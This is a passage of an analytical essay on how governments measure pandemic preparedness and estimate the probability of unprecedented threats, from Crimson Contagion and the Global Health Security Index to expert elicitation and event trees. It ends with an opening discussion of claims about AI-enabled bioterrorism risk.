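Triggers, stockpiles and response plans produce no visible results until an emergency comes. A city that vaccinates its children against measles can count the cases the following year. If it also stores vaccine for a pandemic, it can count the doses, but a year without a pandemic is no evidence that its staff could give them out in time.

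During the Cold War, American officials developed a substitute for measuring results. Lakoff (2022) calls it the "preparedness kit" in *Preparedness Indicators*. Officials first list the actions the government will have to take in an emergency. They then simulate an emergency, compare what people did with what the list required, and work on the differences the next year.

### From nuclear war to influenza

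The tools for measuring preparedness began with planning for nuclear war. In 1957 the Office of Defense Mobilization circulated its classified Mobilization Plan D-Minus to other federal agencies. The plan set out where the bombs would fall and how many people they would kill, and dozens of pages of tables assigned each task to an agency, such as food rationing to the Agriculture Department. In Operation Alert that year, agencies practised their tasks in an imagined attack. One stated aim was to find out which parts of the programme needed "greatest emphasis during the next 12 months". The 1959 edition, the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus*, assumed that 48 million people would be dead or dying and that only about 100,000 of 1.6 million hospital beds would be usable. About 4.5 million people with radiation sickness would need a bed at some point, a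 shortage that a year of preparation could not fix. The plan nevertheless called for a satisfactory state of readiness "verified by periodic exercises".

Officials later applied the same tools to other emergencies. The Office of Emergency Planning (1964) had a plan that covered any threat to national security, and promised to keep it constantly up to date. By the 2010s federal agencies were rehearsing for epidemics several times a year. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. Such exercises can influence policy as well as measure preparedness. *Dark Winter*, for example, helped persuade officials to vaccinate health workers against smallpox.

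### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), it involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new influenza virus and fly home with it, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, with the virus spreading quickly and the stockpiled vaccine a poor match for it.

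Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States, and gave a 90 per cent chance that the pandemic would be of very high severity. That probability was part of the scenario and assumed that the virus already existed. The exercise could test whether a state could get ventilators without anyone estimating how likely such a virus was.

HHS staff played the states, agencies and companies that had not joined. Evaluators wrote down what the participants decided and compared it with the existing plans and policies. They found problems of several kinds:

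- **Authority.** HHS was supposed to lead, but it had no power to give other agencies tasks. One presidential directive put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of domestic emergencies, and another allowed a department such as HHS to take the lead. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which belongs to Homeland Security, each sent the White House its own briefing, with partly different information.
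- **Money.** Making the vaccine would cost $6.2 billion. HHS did not have it, and Congress can take two months or more to provide emergency funds.
- **Supplies.** The country could not make enough vaccine, masks or syringes, and participants expected other countries to keep their own. They never settled whether the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make companies produce more.
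- **Requests.** States had no standard form for requesting ventilators and drugs, so they wrote essays. When nobody acknowledged these, they sent them again, which added to the queue.
- **Schools.** The CDC advised states to delay opening schools for six weeks. Chicago's health department put the cost of closure at about $40 million a week, or $240 million for the six, and state officials realised that some children got their only hot meals at school.

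Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, signed the covering letter to these findings on 9 December 2019. China reported the COVID-19 outbreak 22 days later. The table compares the exercise with what GAO found about the early response.

| Subject | Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | HHS in charge, with other agencies unsure what that meant | The lead passed from HHS to FEMA in March |
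| Supplies | American and world production would fall short | States' needs soon exceeded the national stockpile |
| Information | States unsure where to send requests and reports | Officials in all ten states that GAO interviewed described problems |
| Bringing citizens home | Not tested | Confusion over who was in charge when the first flight from Wuhan landed |
| Duration | Four days | Many months, with high unemployment that one state said nobody had rehearsed |

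The finding about supplies is the most impressive, because it was specific and could easily have been wrong. The finding about leadership is weaker evidence of foresight. Participants had practised an arrangement that the government dropped about two months after the first American cases. Evaluators of almost any large emergency could also report that agencies were confused about their roles. GAO read 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from the previous decade and found 155 problems that involved more than one agency, including 54 with coordination and 52 with information. A problem that turns up every time is probably real, but finding it again does not show that the scenario's designers anticipated COVID-19.

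HHS told GAO that it had been too busy with the pandemic to act on the findings. That is a reasonable excuse for not acting on the findings of Crimson Contagion, which HHS wrote up only weeks before the American response began, but it does not explain why similar problems had kept appearing for ten years. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) blames both long-standing gaps in planning and the Trump administration's first actions, which did not reflect the severity of the crisis. An exercise about forms and funding can do little about the second cause. HHS seems to have noticed this limitation, since it recommended that future exercises also examine the politics of managing a pandemic.

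### A score for every country

An exercise identifies problems in one country, but international agencies and donors wanted results they could compare across countries. WHO's health regulations, as revised in 2005, require every member state to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Lakoff reports that only a fifth of them had met this requirement by 2012, even by their own assessment. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, WHO and an American-led programme introduced external evaluations, in which visiting experts graded a country from "no capacity" to "sustainable capacity" using a 92-page document that consisted almost entirely of tables.

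The Global Health Security Index extended this approach to 195 countries. Two organisations based in Washington, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published it in October 2019, two months after Crimson Contagion. According to Mahajan, they built it from 140 questions, most of them answered with a number or a yes or no. They combined the answers into 34 indicators in six categories of roughly equal weight.

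| Category | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Reports on diseases that pass from animals to people, safety training for laboratory staff |
| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, disease surveillance, reports to WHO |
| Rapid response | Emergency plans, communication with the public |
| Health system | Capacity of clinics and hospitals, access to care |
| Compliance with international norms | Policies and budgets that follow the WHO regulations |
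| Risk environment | Terrorism, armed conflict, effectiveness of government |

The index essentially turns the checklist, the first part of Lakoff's kit, into a number. Because that number is an average, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose one country scores 90 in five categories and 20 for its health system, while another scores 75 in all six. The first averages 78 and ranks above the second. But if a response needs every part to work, as a hospital needs both electricity and nurses, the second country is better prepared.

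The United States ranked first, the United Kingdom second, South Korea ninth, Germany 14th, Singapore 24th and Vietnam 50th. In late February 2020 President Trump cited the American rank to reassure the public. By the end of the year the United States had more than 327,000 deaths from COVID-19 and the fourth-highest death rate in the world, according to a *Washington Post* editorial that Lakoff quotes. South Korea, Germany, Singapore and Vietnam had done far better in the early stages. Mahajan compared many countries over the first twelve months and found it "striking how little correlation there is" between their rank and their experience of the pandemic.

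### Was the test fair?

Other researchers had begun testing the index within months. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) describes a series of articles that compared countries' scores with their COVID-19 deaths per head. This comparison is biased against the index because countries differ in the age of their populations and in how completely they record deaths.

Two hypothetical countries have a million infections each, and the virus kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. In the first country, a fifth of the infected are over 65, and 10,800 people die. In the second, only a twentieth are over 65, and 3,450 die. If the first country records 90 per cent of its deaths and the second records 30 per cent, the official tolls are 9,720 and 1,035. The first country appears to have done about nine times as badly, although both had the same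 number of infections.

Rich countries tend to have higher scores, older populations and better laboratories, which themselves earn points in the index. An older population raises a country's death rate, and better laboratories help it count more of its COVID-19 deaths, so both make the index look worse than it is. Correcting for age and missed deaths could therefore reveal a relation between score and survival that the raw figures hide. The GHS Index project team later compared the 2019 scores with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be normal for the period, which depends much less on whether doctors diagnosed COVID-19. Its findings highlighted sociopolitical and governance variables.

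These corrections matter most for comparisons between rich and poor countries and do little to justify the American rank. Germany has an older population than the United States and could count its deaths reliably, so adjusting for age widens the gap between the two countries. The index failed to put the leading countries in the right order, though a defender could reasonably claim that it separates strong health systems from weak ones worldwide.

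### Ready for a different outbreak

According to Lakoff, the index measured readiness for a particular scenario. Its designers had in mind something like the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which health officials could stop by detecting a new pathogen early and containing it. Once COVID-19 had spread too far to contain, those abilities were no longer enough. Lakoff suggests that the index may have ranked countries accurately for the kind of outbreak its designers imagined. If so, they had the same problem as the civil defence planners who had to choose which bomb to plan for.

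This explains why laboratories and reporting systems did not protect the United States later in 2020, but it explains the early months less well. Several countries, including Vietnam, contained the virus at first. An index of the ability to contain an outbreak should have been most accurate at that stage, yet it had ranked Vietnam 49 places below the United States, which failed to contain the virus.

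Mahajan thinks the designers left out much of what mattered. Their questions about political risk mostly concerned coups, terrorism and territorial control, the usual signs of a fragile state. In the pandemic it mattered more whether national and local governments could work together, whether leaders took the threat seriously, whether people trusted health officials, and whether there was institutional memory of an earlier epidemic. Mahajan doubts that more indicators would solve the problem, because successful countries combined these strengths in quite different ways.

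This account explains the early months better than Lakoff's, but it is much easier to construct in hindsight. Mahajan finds that every country that did well had "significant state capacity", which is not very informative if success is how we recognise that capacity. In 2019 many people would have said that the United States had plenty of it. Testing the explanation would require another index, one that rated governments on coordination and trust before the next pandemic. Mahajan's evidence also stops after a year, before vaccines had reached most of the world.

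Another possibility is that the United States had the abilities but did not use them. The index team could offer this defence, and it is probably partly true. But a score for unused ability is of limited use to someone who wants to know how a country will respond. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, by Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, discusses what such measures are for. A companion article, *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*, argues that prediction is only one test of a measure and calls for tools that capture how well officials coordinate and make decisions.

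Exercises already do some of this. In August 2019, American officials who tried to use their country's plans discovered that they disagreed about who was in charge. In October, the United States came first in a ranking that gave credit for having plans. This suggests that the exercise was the better guide, but it is only one case, and nobody had run the same exercise in Germany or Vietnam to see whether officials there would have been less confused.

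### Can a government ever pass?

Lakoff observes that whenever experts ask whether a country is prepared, the answer is "inevitably 'no'", because they can always find some gap. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how prepared the country is. Suppose evaluators would report gaps in 99 out of 100 badly prepared governments and in 95 out of 100 well-prepared ones. Someone who thought a government equally likely to be well or badly prepared should, on hearing that evaluators had found gaps, lower the chance that it was well prepared only from 50 per cent to 49.

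The same problem affects one defence of the index, its developers' point that it found low preparedness throughout the world. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the *BMJ*, agrees that the index was right about the world in general, though not about individual countries. But a warning that everyone is unprepared would have been hard to prove wrong. The average score in the 2021 edition was 38.9 out of 100, according to the GHS Index's *Global preparedness*, only 0.1 higher than in 2019, although countries had just spent two years building test centres and giving vaccinations. Either very little of that work counted as lasting preparation, or the index is not sensitive enough to register it. The 2021 edition also warned that countries were unprepared for biological events more damaging than COVID-19, so even a government that had learned everything it could from the pandemic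 would still have had work to do.

Defenders of exercises reasonably reply that the purpose is to find gaps, and that an exercise too easy to reveal any is a waste of money. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that a problem found in one exercise tends to become the subject of the next, and that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009 as a result. If they are right, exercises could produce just as many findings every year even as the country became much better prepared, because each would focus on whatever still didn't work.

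GAO's evidence casts some doubt on this but does not refute it. The same kinds of problem recurred for a decade and then again in 2020, but these categories are very broad. "Coordination" includes both a missing telephone number and a dispute over who commands the response. GAO did not check what agencies had done about each finding, but it did establish that nobody was responsible for checking and that no procedure existed for reviewing results across agencies or making sure they fixed the problems they had found. GAO could obtain reports or similar documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For some of the others, nobody had written a report.

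Outsiders can't easily check either. HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people who needed to know its contents and told them to keep it in a locked container. The public got it in September 2020, through a freedom of information request. Officials who do write reports may be less than frank because they worry about liability, which a paper from the National Academies lists among the barriers to useful reports. The paper also says there is no standard method for writing them.

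A government could design an assessment it could pass by setting the standard beforehand and repeating the same test. For example, it might require HHS to answer every state's request for ventilators within 24 hours. If the answers took five days in the first exercise, two days in the second and 20 hours in the third, HHS would have met the standard and could stop working on that problem. But the scenario would have to stay much the same, so officials might get better at the exercise without getting better at handling a different epidemic. A sensible programme would probably repeat some tests and change others.

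Even a fair test would not show which gaps are worth closing. Mahajan points out that a poor country with no history of diseases passing from animals to people may reasonably build clinics before a surveillance system for such diseases, although the missing system will lower its score. A government that treats every missing item on the checklist as a failure will neglect needs that the checklist leaves out.

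Some gaps cost so little to close that the likelihood of an emergency hardly matters. In 2019 the American government could have decided which department would lead, and printed a standard request form, for almost nothing. The $10 billion contingency fund that HHS proposed would also have cost fairly little until a pandemic came, provided that Congress attached a sensible trigger to it. But factories that can make masks and syringes for the whole country have to be paid for every year. As with the city's second power line, whether they are worth the money depends on how likely the emergency is, and officials could not learn that from Crimson Contagion.

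## Putting probabilities on events that have no record

Critics can raise a serious objection to Collier and Lakoff's contrast when officials face decisions such as whether to pay for mask factories. Even without a base rate for a threat, anyone can estimate its probability from their own judgment and act on that estimate. On this view, no threat is strictly incalculable, and the advisers of 1976 who kept their odds to themselves withheld exactly the information the government needed.

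### Degrees of belief

A subjective probability measures how strongly somebody believes that something will happen. Suppose an official can choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if terrorists release a deadly pathogen within ten years, and the other pays $100 if the official draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. The official prefers the urn ticket if 50 of the balls are red, but prefers the attack ticket if only one is. If the official finds the two tickets equally attractive at some number in between, say five red balls, the official's probability of an attack is 5 per cent.

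In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives an attack a 30 per cent chance and no attack an 80 per cent chance should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is an attack, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so this person spends $110 to get back $100 whatever happens. This test detects inconsistency but not error, so someone who gives the two outcomes 5 and 95 per cent passes it, as does someone who gives them 60 and 40.

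Defenders of subjective probability add that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If the city preparing for a two-week power cut buys generators for the waterworks and the hospitals but turns down the fuel depot, it is acting as though the chance of one is between 1 and 5 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the argument to risk management in general and uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to launch or wait. When doing nothing is one of the options, officials have to use experts' rough and disputed estimates because they have nothing better.

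Every purchase has a break-even probability, but officials may not believe the number that an observer works out from their spending. The range of 1 to 5 per cent assumes that the city would pay $5 million to prevent a death. If it would pay only $1 million, the same purchases imply a chance between 5 and 25 per cent. If it turned down the depot because it had run out of money, its choices imply no upper limit. An official who states a probability at least lets other people see which of these explanations is right, though whether the number deserves trust depends on how the official arrived at it.

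### Asking experts

The most direct method is to ask people who know the subject. In a structured elicitation, an analyst words the question precisely, tests it on a few people, chooses experts with different backgrounds, and asks each for a single probability, a range and their reasons. The analyst usually summarises the experts' probabilities as an average or a median.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, examine a less careful attempt. In 2004 and 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar polled 85 security experts about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. One question asked for the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" in the next ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 20 and an average of 32.6. Some of the spread may come from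 the wording, since one expert could take "numerous" to mean twenty deaths and another twenty thousand. Across all the attack questions, about three times as many answers fell in the fifties as in the forties or the sixties. Many of the answers in the fifties were probably 50 per cent, which people often say to mean they have no idea.

No such attack had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly, and that experts with good foresight would mostly have answered below 10 per cent. This conclusion is too harsh, because if the true chance was 20 per cent, there was still an 80 per cent chance that the decade would pass without an attack. The lack of an attack is therefore weak evidence against the median expert, and strong evidence only against those who were nearly certain of one.

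The other three kinds of attack did not occur either, which adds a little evidence about the experts' accuracy. Their average estimates of the chance of an attack within ten years were 29.2 per cent for a nuclear attack, 30.5 per cent for a chemical one and 39.8 per cent for a radiological "dirty bomb". If the four dangers were independent, the estimates implied about a 20 per cent chance of escaping all of them. The experts may have been somewhat too pessimistic, but this result is not enough to prove it.

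An analyst can check the experts' estimates for consistency immediately. The median answer for a biological attack within five years was 10 per cent. If the danger was the same in both halves of the decade, the ten-year figure should be 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and the median answer was 20. As a group, the experts were almost perfectly consistent, even though their individual answers covered the whole scale. For a more demanding check, the analyst can include some questions whose answers are already known and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. But an expert who can estimate the number of past bombings may be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of a first man-made epidemic.

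Ten years after Lugar, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed experts on biological weapons and again got widely scattered answers. They asked because a government weighing the security risks of biological research needs to know how likely a biological attack is and how likely somebody is to misuse legitimate research. Suppose a restriction on research is justified only if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. If many experts put the chance above 10 per cent and many put it below, the survey doesn't establish whether the restriction is justified, and a government that looks only at the average will miss the disagreement.

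People tend to look only at the average. Lugar warned that the poll was not scientific and wanted it to start a discussion. But Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, 105 of them with little or no criticism.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Experts may find it easier to estimate the probability of each step in an attack than the probability of the whole attack. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that some group tries to make a biological weapon. A group that tries has a 20 per cent chance of getting a dangerous strain, a group with the strain has a 10 per cent chance of growing enough of it, and a group that has grown enough has a 50 per cent chance of spreading it. The yearly chance of an attack is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Analysts call a diagram of such steps an event tree. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*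 takes a similar approach to epidemics that AI might help someone cause.

Outsiders can check some of the steps separately. Court records give an idea of how many groups have tried, and a laboratory can find out how hard a strain is to grow. But errors multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the four true figures is twice the estimate, the true risk is 16 times the estimate. Each step also depends on the ones before. A group skilled enough to get a dangerous strain is more likely than the average group to be able to grow it, so an expert who uses the figure for the average group will underestimate the total risk.

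The American government used this method on a large scale. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. The first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 pathogens. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for steps such as terrorists choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it. Computer models of disease estimated how many people would fall ill.

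DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work. The review committee found the assessment unsuitable for managing risk and advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) explain the committee's reasons in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, written on behalf of five of its members.

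The committee's main complaint was that the experts had given probabilities for terrorists' choices as they would for an earthquake. It held that the probability of an adversary's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and that the analyst should work out which attack would best serve the terrorists, given the defences they can see. An invented example shows why this matters. An attacker can choose among three pathogens, which would kill 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, and the government can buy a drug that would cut deaths from the worst one to 50.

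| How the attacker chooses | Expected deaths without the drug | Expected deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each pathogen is equally likely | 3,700 | 383 |
| Whichever would kill most people | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The middle one, because it is easiest to grow | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An analyst who keeps the three probabilities fixed at one third will conclude that the drug reduces expected deaths to 383, but an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to the middle pathogen and kill 1,000.

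Parnell and colleagues also argue that the method would have made the attacks of September 11 look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by another for the weapon. This argument is less convincing, because an analyst who adds up 1,000 possible attacks, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, still gets a total of nearly 10 per cent. A low figure for one attack is a mistake only if the analyst had reason to think the attackers would prefer that attack to the others.

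In its reply, DHS (2008) objected that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists always knew which attack would do most harm. It argued that American officials often could not predict this even after years of modelling, so terrorists presumably couldn't either. Terrorists would choose according to the harm they expected, so they may pick the middle pathogen in the table and make the drug useless. DHS added that the intelligence analysts who gave the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted, and that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting that they might have done so.

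DHS is right that the committee's models need information about terrorists' beliefs that nobody has, but its own figures depended on the same information. Its experts had to make assumptions about those beliefs, which readers could not examine. The committee's approach at least requires analysts to write down what they assume the terrorists want and know, and to change the probabilities when the government changes its defences.

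The National Research Council and DHS also disagreed about simple matters of fact. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results. DHS admitted to one mistake, but said it had not affected the results. It also reported that a simpler method had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking, which is much less reassuring if the same people supplied the judgements for both methods. The original report was secret, and DHS released only parts of it, so outsiders could not easily decide who was right.

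The committee's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the disease models needed figures nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, even anthrax, so their detailed results gave an illusion of precision. The committee was not rejecting subjective probability, though. Its own proposed model still treats a terrorist's success in acquiring a pathogen as an uncertain event, and somebody has to estimate its probability.

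### Rerunning the near misses

In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo (2017) looks for evidence in disasters that almost happened. An analyst takes a past event, asks what small change would have made it a disaster, and estimates how likely that change was. The analyst can then compare the losses that might have occurred, and their probabilities, with the figures from an ordinary model.

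On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, counting periods of volcanic unrest as well as eruptions could have roughly tripled the estimated chance of an eruption. Before 1995 the volcano had last erupted in 1630, so the eruption record alone suggested a yearly chance of roughly 0.3 per cent. But the volcano had also been restless three times in the hundred years before, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo multiplies the yearly frequency of such periods by the chance that one of them leads to an eruption. If that chance was one in three, the yearly chance of an eruption was 0.03 × 1/3, or 1 per cent, which is about what Woo thinks scientists should have used. The standard catalogue of volcanoes left out the restless periods. The eruption that began in 1995 destroyed the island's capital two years later.

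Woo treats terrorist plots in the same way. In 2006 the authorities stopped a plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Based on the number of people involved, Woo puts its chance of success at about 8 per cent. If the authorities foiled ten such plots, the record would contain no attacks, but this would be partly luck, because the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent.

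This approach also makes it possible to judge false alarms more fairly. In 1976, officials evacuated part of Guadeloupe because they feared a major volcanic eruption, which never came. Critics long regarded the evacuation as a costly mistake. Woo cites a later study that reconstructed the evidence available at the time and concluded that the danger had justified the evacuation.

Some of these probabilities are much easier to check than others. At one point in 2004, forecasters gave Hurricane Ivan a 25 per cent chance of hitting New Orleans. Forecasters track many storms, so an analyst can check whether about a quarter of such warnings come true. Nobody can do this for the 8 per cent figure, which comes from a model of how security services trace a plotter's contacts.

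Woo's reruns are also one-sided, because they mostly cover ways the past could have been worse. To estimate a rate fairly, an analyst would also have to rerun the disasters that did happen and count how often they would not have happened. The method works best when a single change separates the near miss from the disaster, such as a storm turning left instead of right. A group that fails to grow a pathogen may be several steps short of causing an epidemic, in which case the analyst again needs an event tree.

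### When the calculation itself is wrong

Any of these methods can produce a very small number, which may then look more certain than it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a chance of one in a billion has found the chance of the event if the argument is sound. To get the chance that matters, one has to allow for a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

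P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is right, and the second the case in which it is wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 = 0.00001099

or about eleven in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so there is little point in refining the original calculation.

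A 1 per cent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers examined them all as closely as those in leading journals. Physicists make mistakes even when a great deal is at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

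Ord and colleagues' main example concerns particle colliders, which some people feared might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk from one American collider below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk when the argument fails.

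That figure is the formula's weak point because, as Ord and colleagues admit, people have very little idea what it should be in the collider case. In the example above, if the risk given a mistake is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total rises to about 101 in a million. If it is 1 in 100,000, the total is barely above the original one in a million. The correction is therefore a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it can't be used to calculate reliable replacements.

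This correction can also lower alarming estimates. Suppose someone argues that the chance of an attack is 50 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, the corrected figure is about 35 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that the correction can work in both directions, though they are concerned with arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

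A second, independent argument helps much more than a more precise estimate. If two arguments both put the risk at one in a million and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk when both are wrong is still one in a thousand, the total risk falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. The benefit is much smaller when the arguments share an assumption, because a single mistake could invalidate both.

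### Events that nobody has listed

All of these methods require somebody to describe what might happen before estimating how likely it is. Limor Samimian-Darash, an anthropologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came to doubt this starting point while studying how Israel prepared for pandemic influenza. She told Dostaler in *Working with Uncertainty* that she separates "possible uncertainty" from "potential uncertainty". Under possible uncertainty, officials know from experience what kinds of thing can happen but not which will, so they can list the alternatives and give each one odds. They cannot do this under potential uncertainty, because what happens may be something that no known possibility covers.

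Her example of a possible event is a smallpox attack. *The Re-forming State* calls pandemic influenza a "virtual" event, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's term for something that can take many different forms when it becomes actual. Lakoff describes threats whose probability officials can't calculate, as though a number were missing, but with a virtual event the form is uncertain too. *Governing future potential biothreats* (2013) argues that officials can also govern through techniques that keep the uncertainty open. Syndromic surveillance is one, because it needs no list of diseases.

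The planners of Turning Point, Israel's national emergency exercise, have invented a different crisis almost every year since 2007, including rocket attacks, a cyberattack on a power station and an earthquake. They choose something serious and plausible, without claiming that it will happen. In *Practicing Uncertainty*, Samimian-Darash quotes a planner who told her, "This is not a prophecy, it's a decision." When ministries and cities act out the story, their responses create problems that the planners had not written into it. She contrasts this with a drill in which schoolchildren walk to a shelter and everyone already knows the right response.

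A panel of experts and an event tree cannot cover every threat. Lugar could not have asked for the probability of an attack that nobody had thought of, and an event tree gives no probability to a missing branch. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have listed radioactivity as a possible source of error, because nobody had discovered it.

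But a defender of subjective probability can still put a probability on being surprised. Ord and colleagues use Kelvin as an example of a flawed theory. The chance of such a flaw is part of P(not A), and nobody has to describe the flaw to estimate it. An official can treat epidemics similarly. If 5 of the last 20 serious outbreaks had causes that planners had not listed, 25 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one will too. This estimate is crude and doesn't help anyone choose which drug to buy, but it might well influence how much a country spends on general laboratories and hospital beds.

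Influenza is also a rather poor example of an event beyond known possibilities. Several pandemics are on record, and before 2009 an expert could have given odds that the next would kill fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it infected, though nobody could have described the particular virus. Whether an event counts as possible or potential therefore depends partly on how much detail officials ask for, much as a base rate depends on the choice of reference class.

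Even techniques that keep uncertainty open have settings that imply probabilities. Suppose investigating an alarm from a surveillance system costs $10,000 and catching a real epidemic early saves $100 million. Investigation is worthwhile if more than 1 alarm in 10,000 is real. A health department that ignores the alarms is acting as though the share is lower, whether or not it knows of any disease that could cause them. Samimian-Darash doesn't deny this, since she is describing what officials do rather than advising them what to do. Her distinction explains why they can prepare without estimating the probability of each disease, but it doesn't show that they can set a budget without estimating any probabilities.

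Each year, the US Treasury invents a terrorist attack and makes insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay, but not how likely the attack is (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240 billion, but the Treasury would still need a probability to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for catastrophes involving AI, partly because thinking through a disaster suggests ways to prevent it.

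## What claims about AI-enabled pandemics rest on

An AI-enabled pandemic is one that people cause after AI has helped them make or release a pathogen. No such pandemic is on record, so people who warn of one draw on earlier biological attacks, laboratory trials, expert forecasts and mathematical models. Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the claim.

### From an intention to an epidemic

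In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that releasing a plague takes both motive and ability, and that very few people have both. Somebody with the ability is probably a trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill strangers in large numbers usually lack the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by coaching an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps people with their computers.

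The claim has five links:

1. Somebody wants to kill a great many people and chooses disease as the means.
2. An AI model gives that person help they could not have got elsewhere. Researchers call this extra ability uplift.
3. The person gets the materials and makes the pathogen in a real laboratory, and nobody stops them.
4. The person releases it.
5. It spreads from one person to another and kills on a large scale.

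Amodei puts no number on the chain as a whole, and would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But Amodei argues that a small chance, added up over millions of people and a few years, becomes a serious risk. The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may be motivated to attack, since most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, and an epidemic is hard to aim and might infect the attacker. Amodei calls this flimsy protection because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

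That conclusion is too hasty. If each of the other four links held 30 per cent of the time, the motive would have to arise more than a hundred times, on average, to produce one epidemic.

Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), argue that saying confidently whether AI adds to biological risk requires a sound theory of how it could and a robust method for testing that theory. They reviewed research on AI models that supply information and plans, and on specialised AI tools for designing biological material. They found the studies to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. Amodei's chain is a reasonable attempt at such a theory, but some of its links have been tested much better than others.

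### The record of biological attacks

Biological attacks have been rare. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, mentions the government of Rhodesia, whose chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. Its earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a biodefence researcher. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic.

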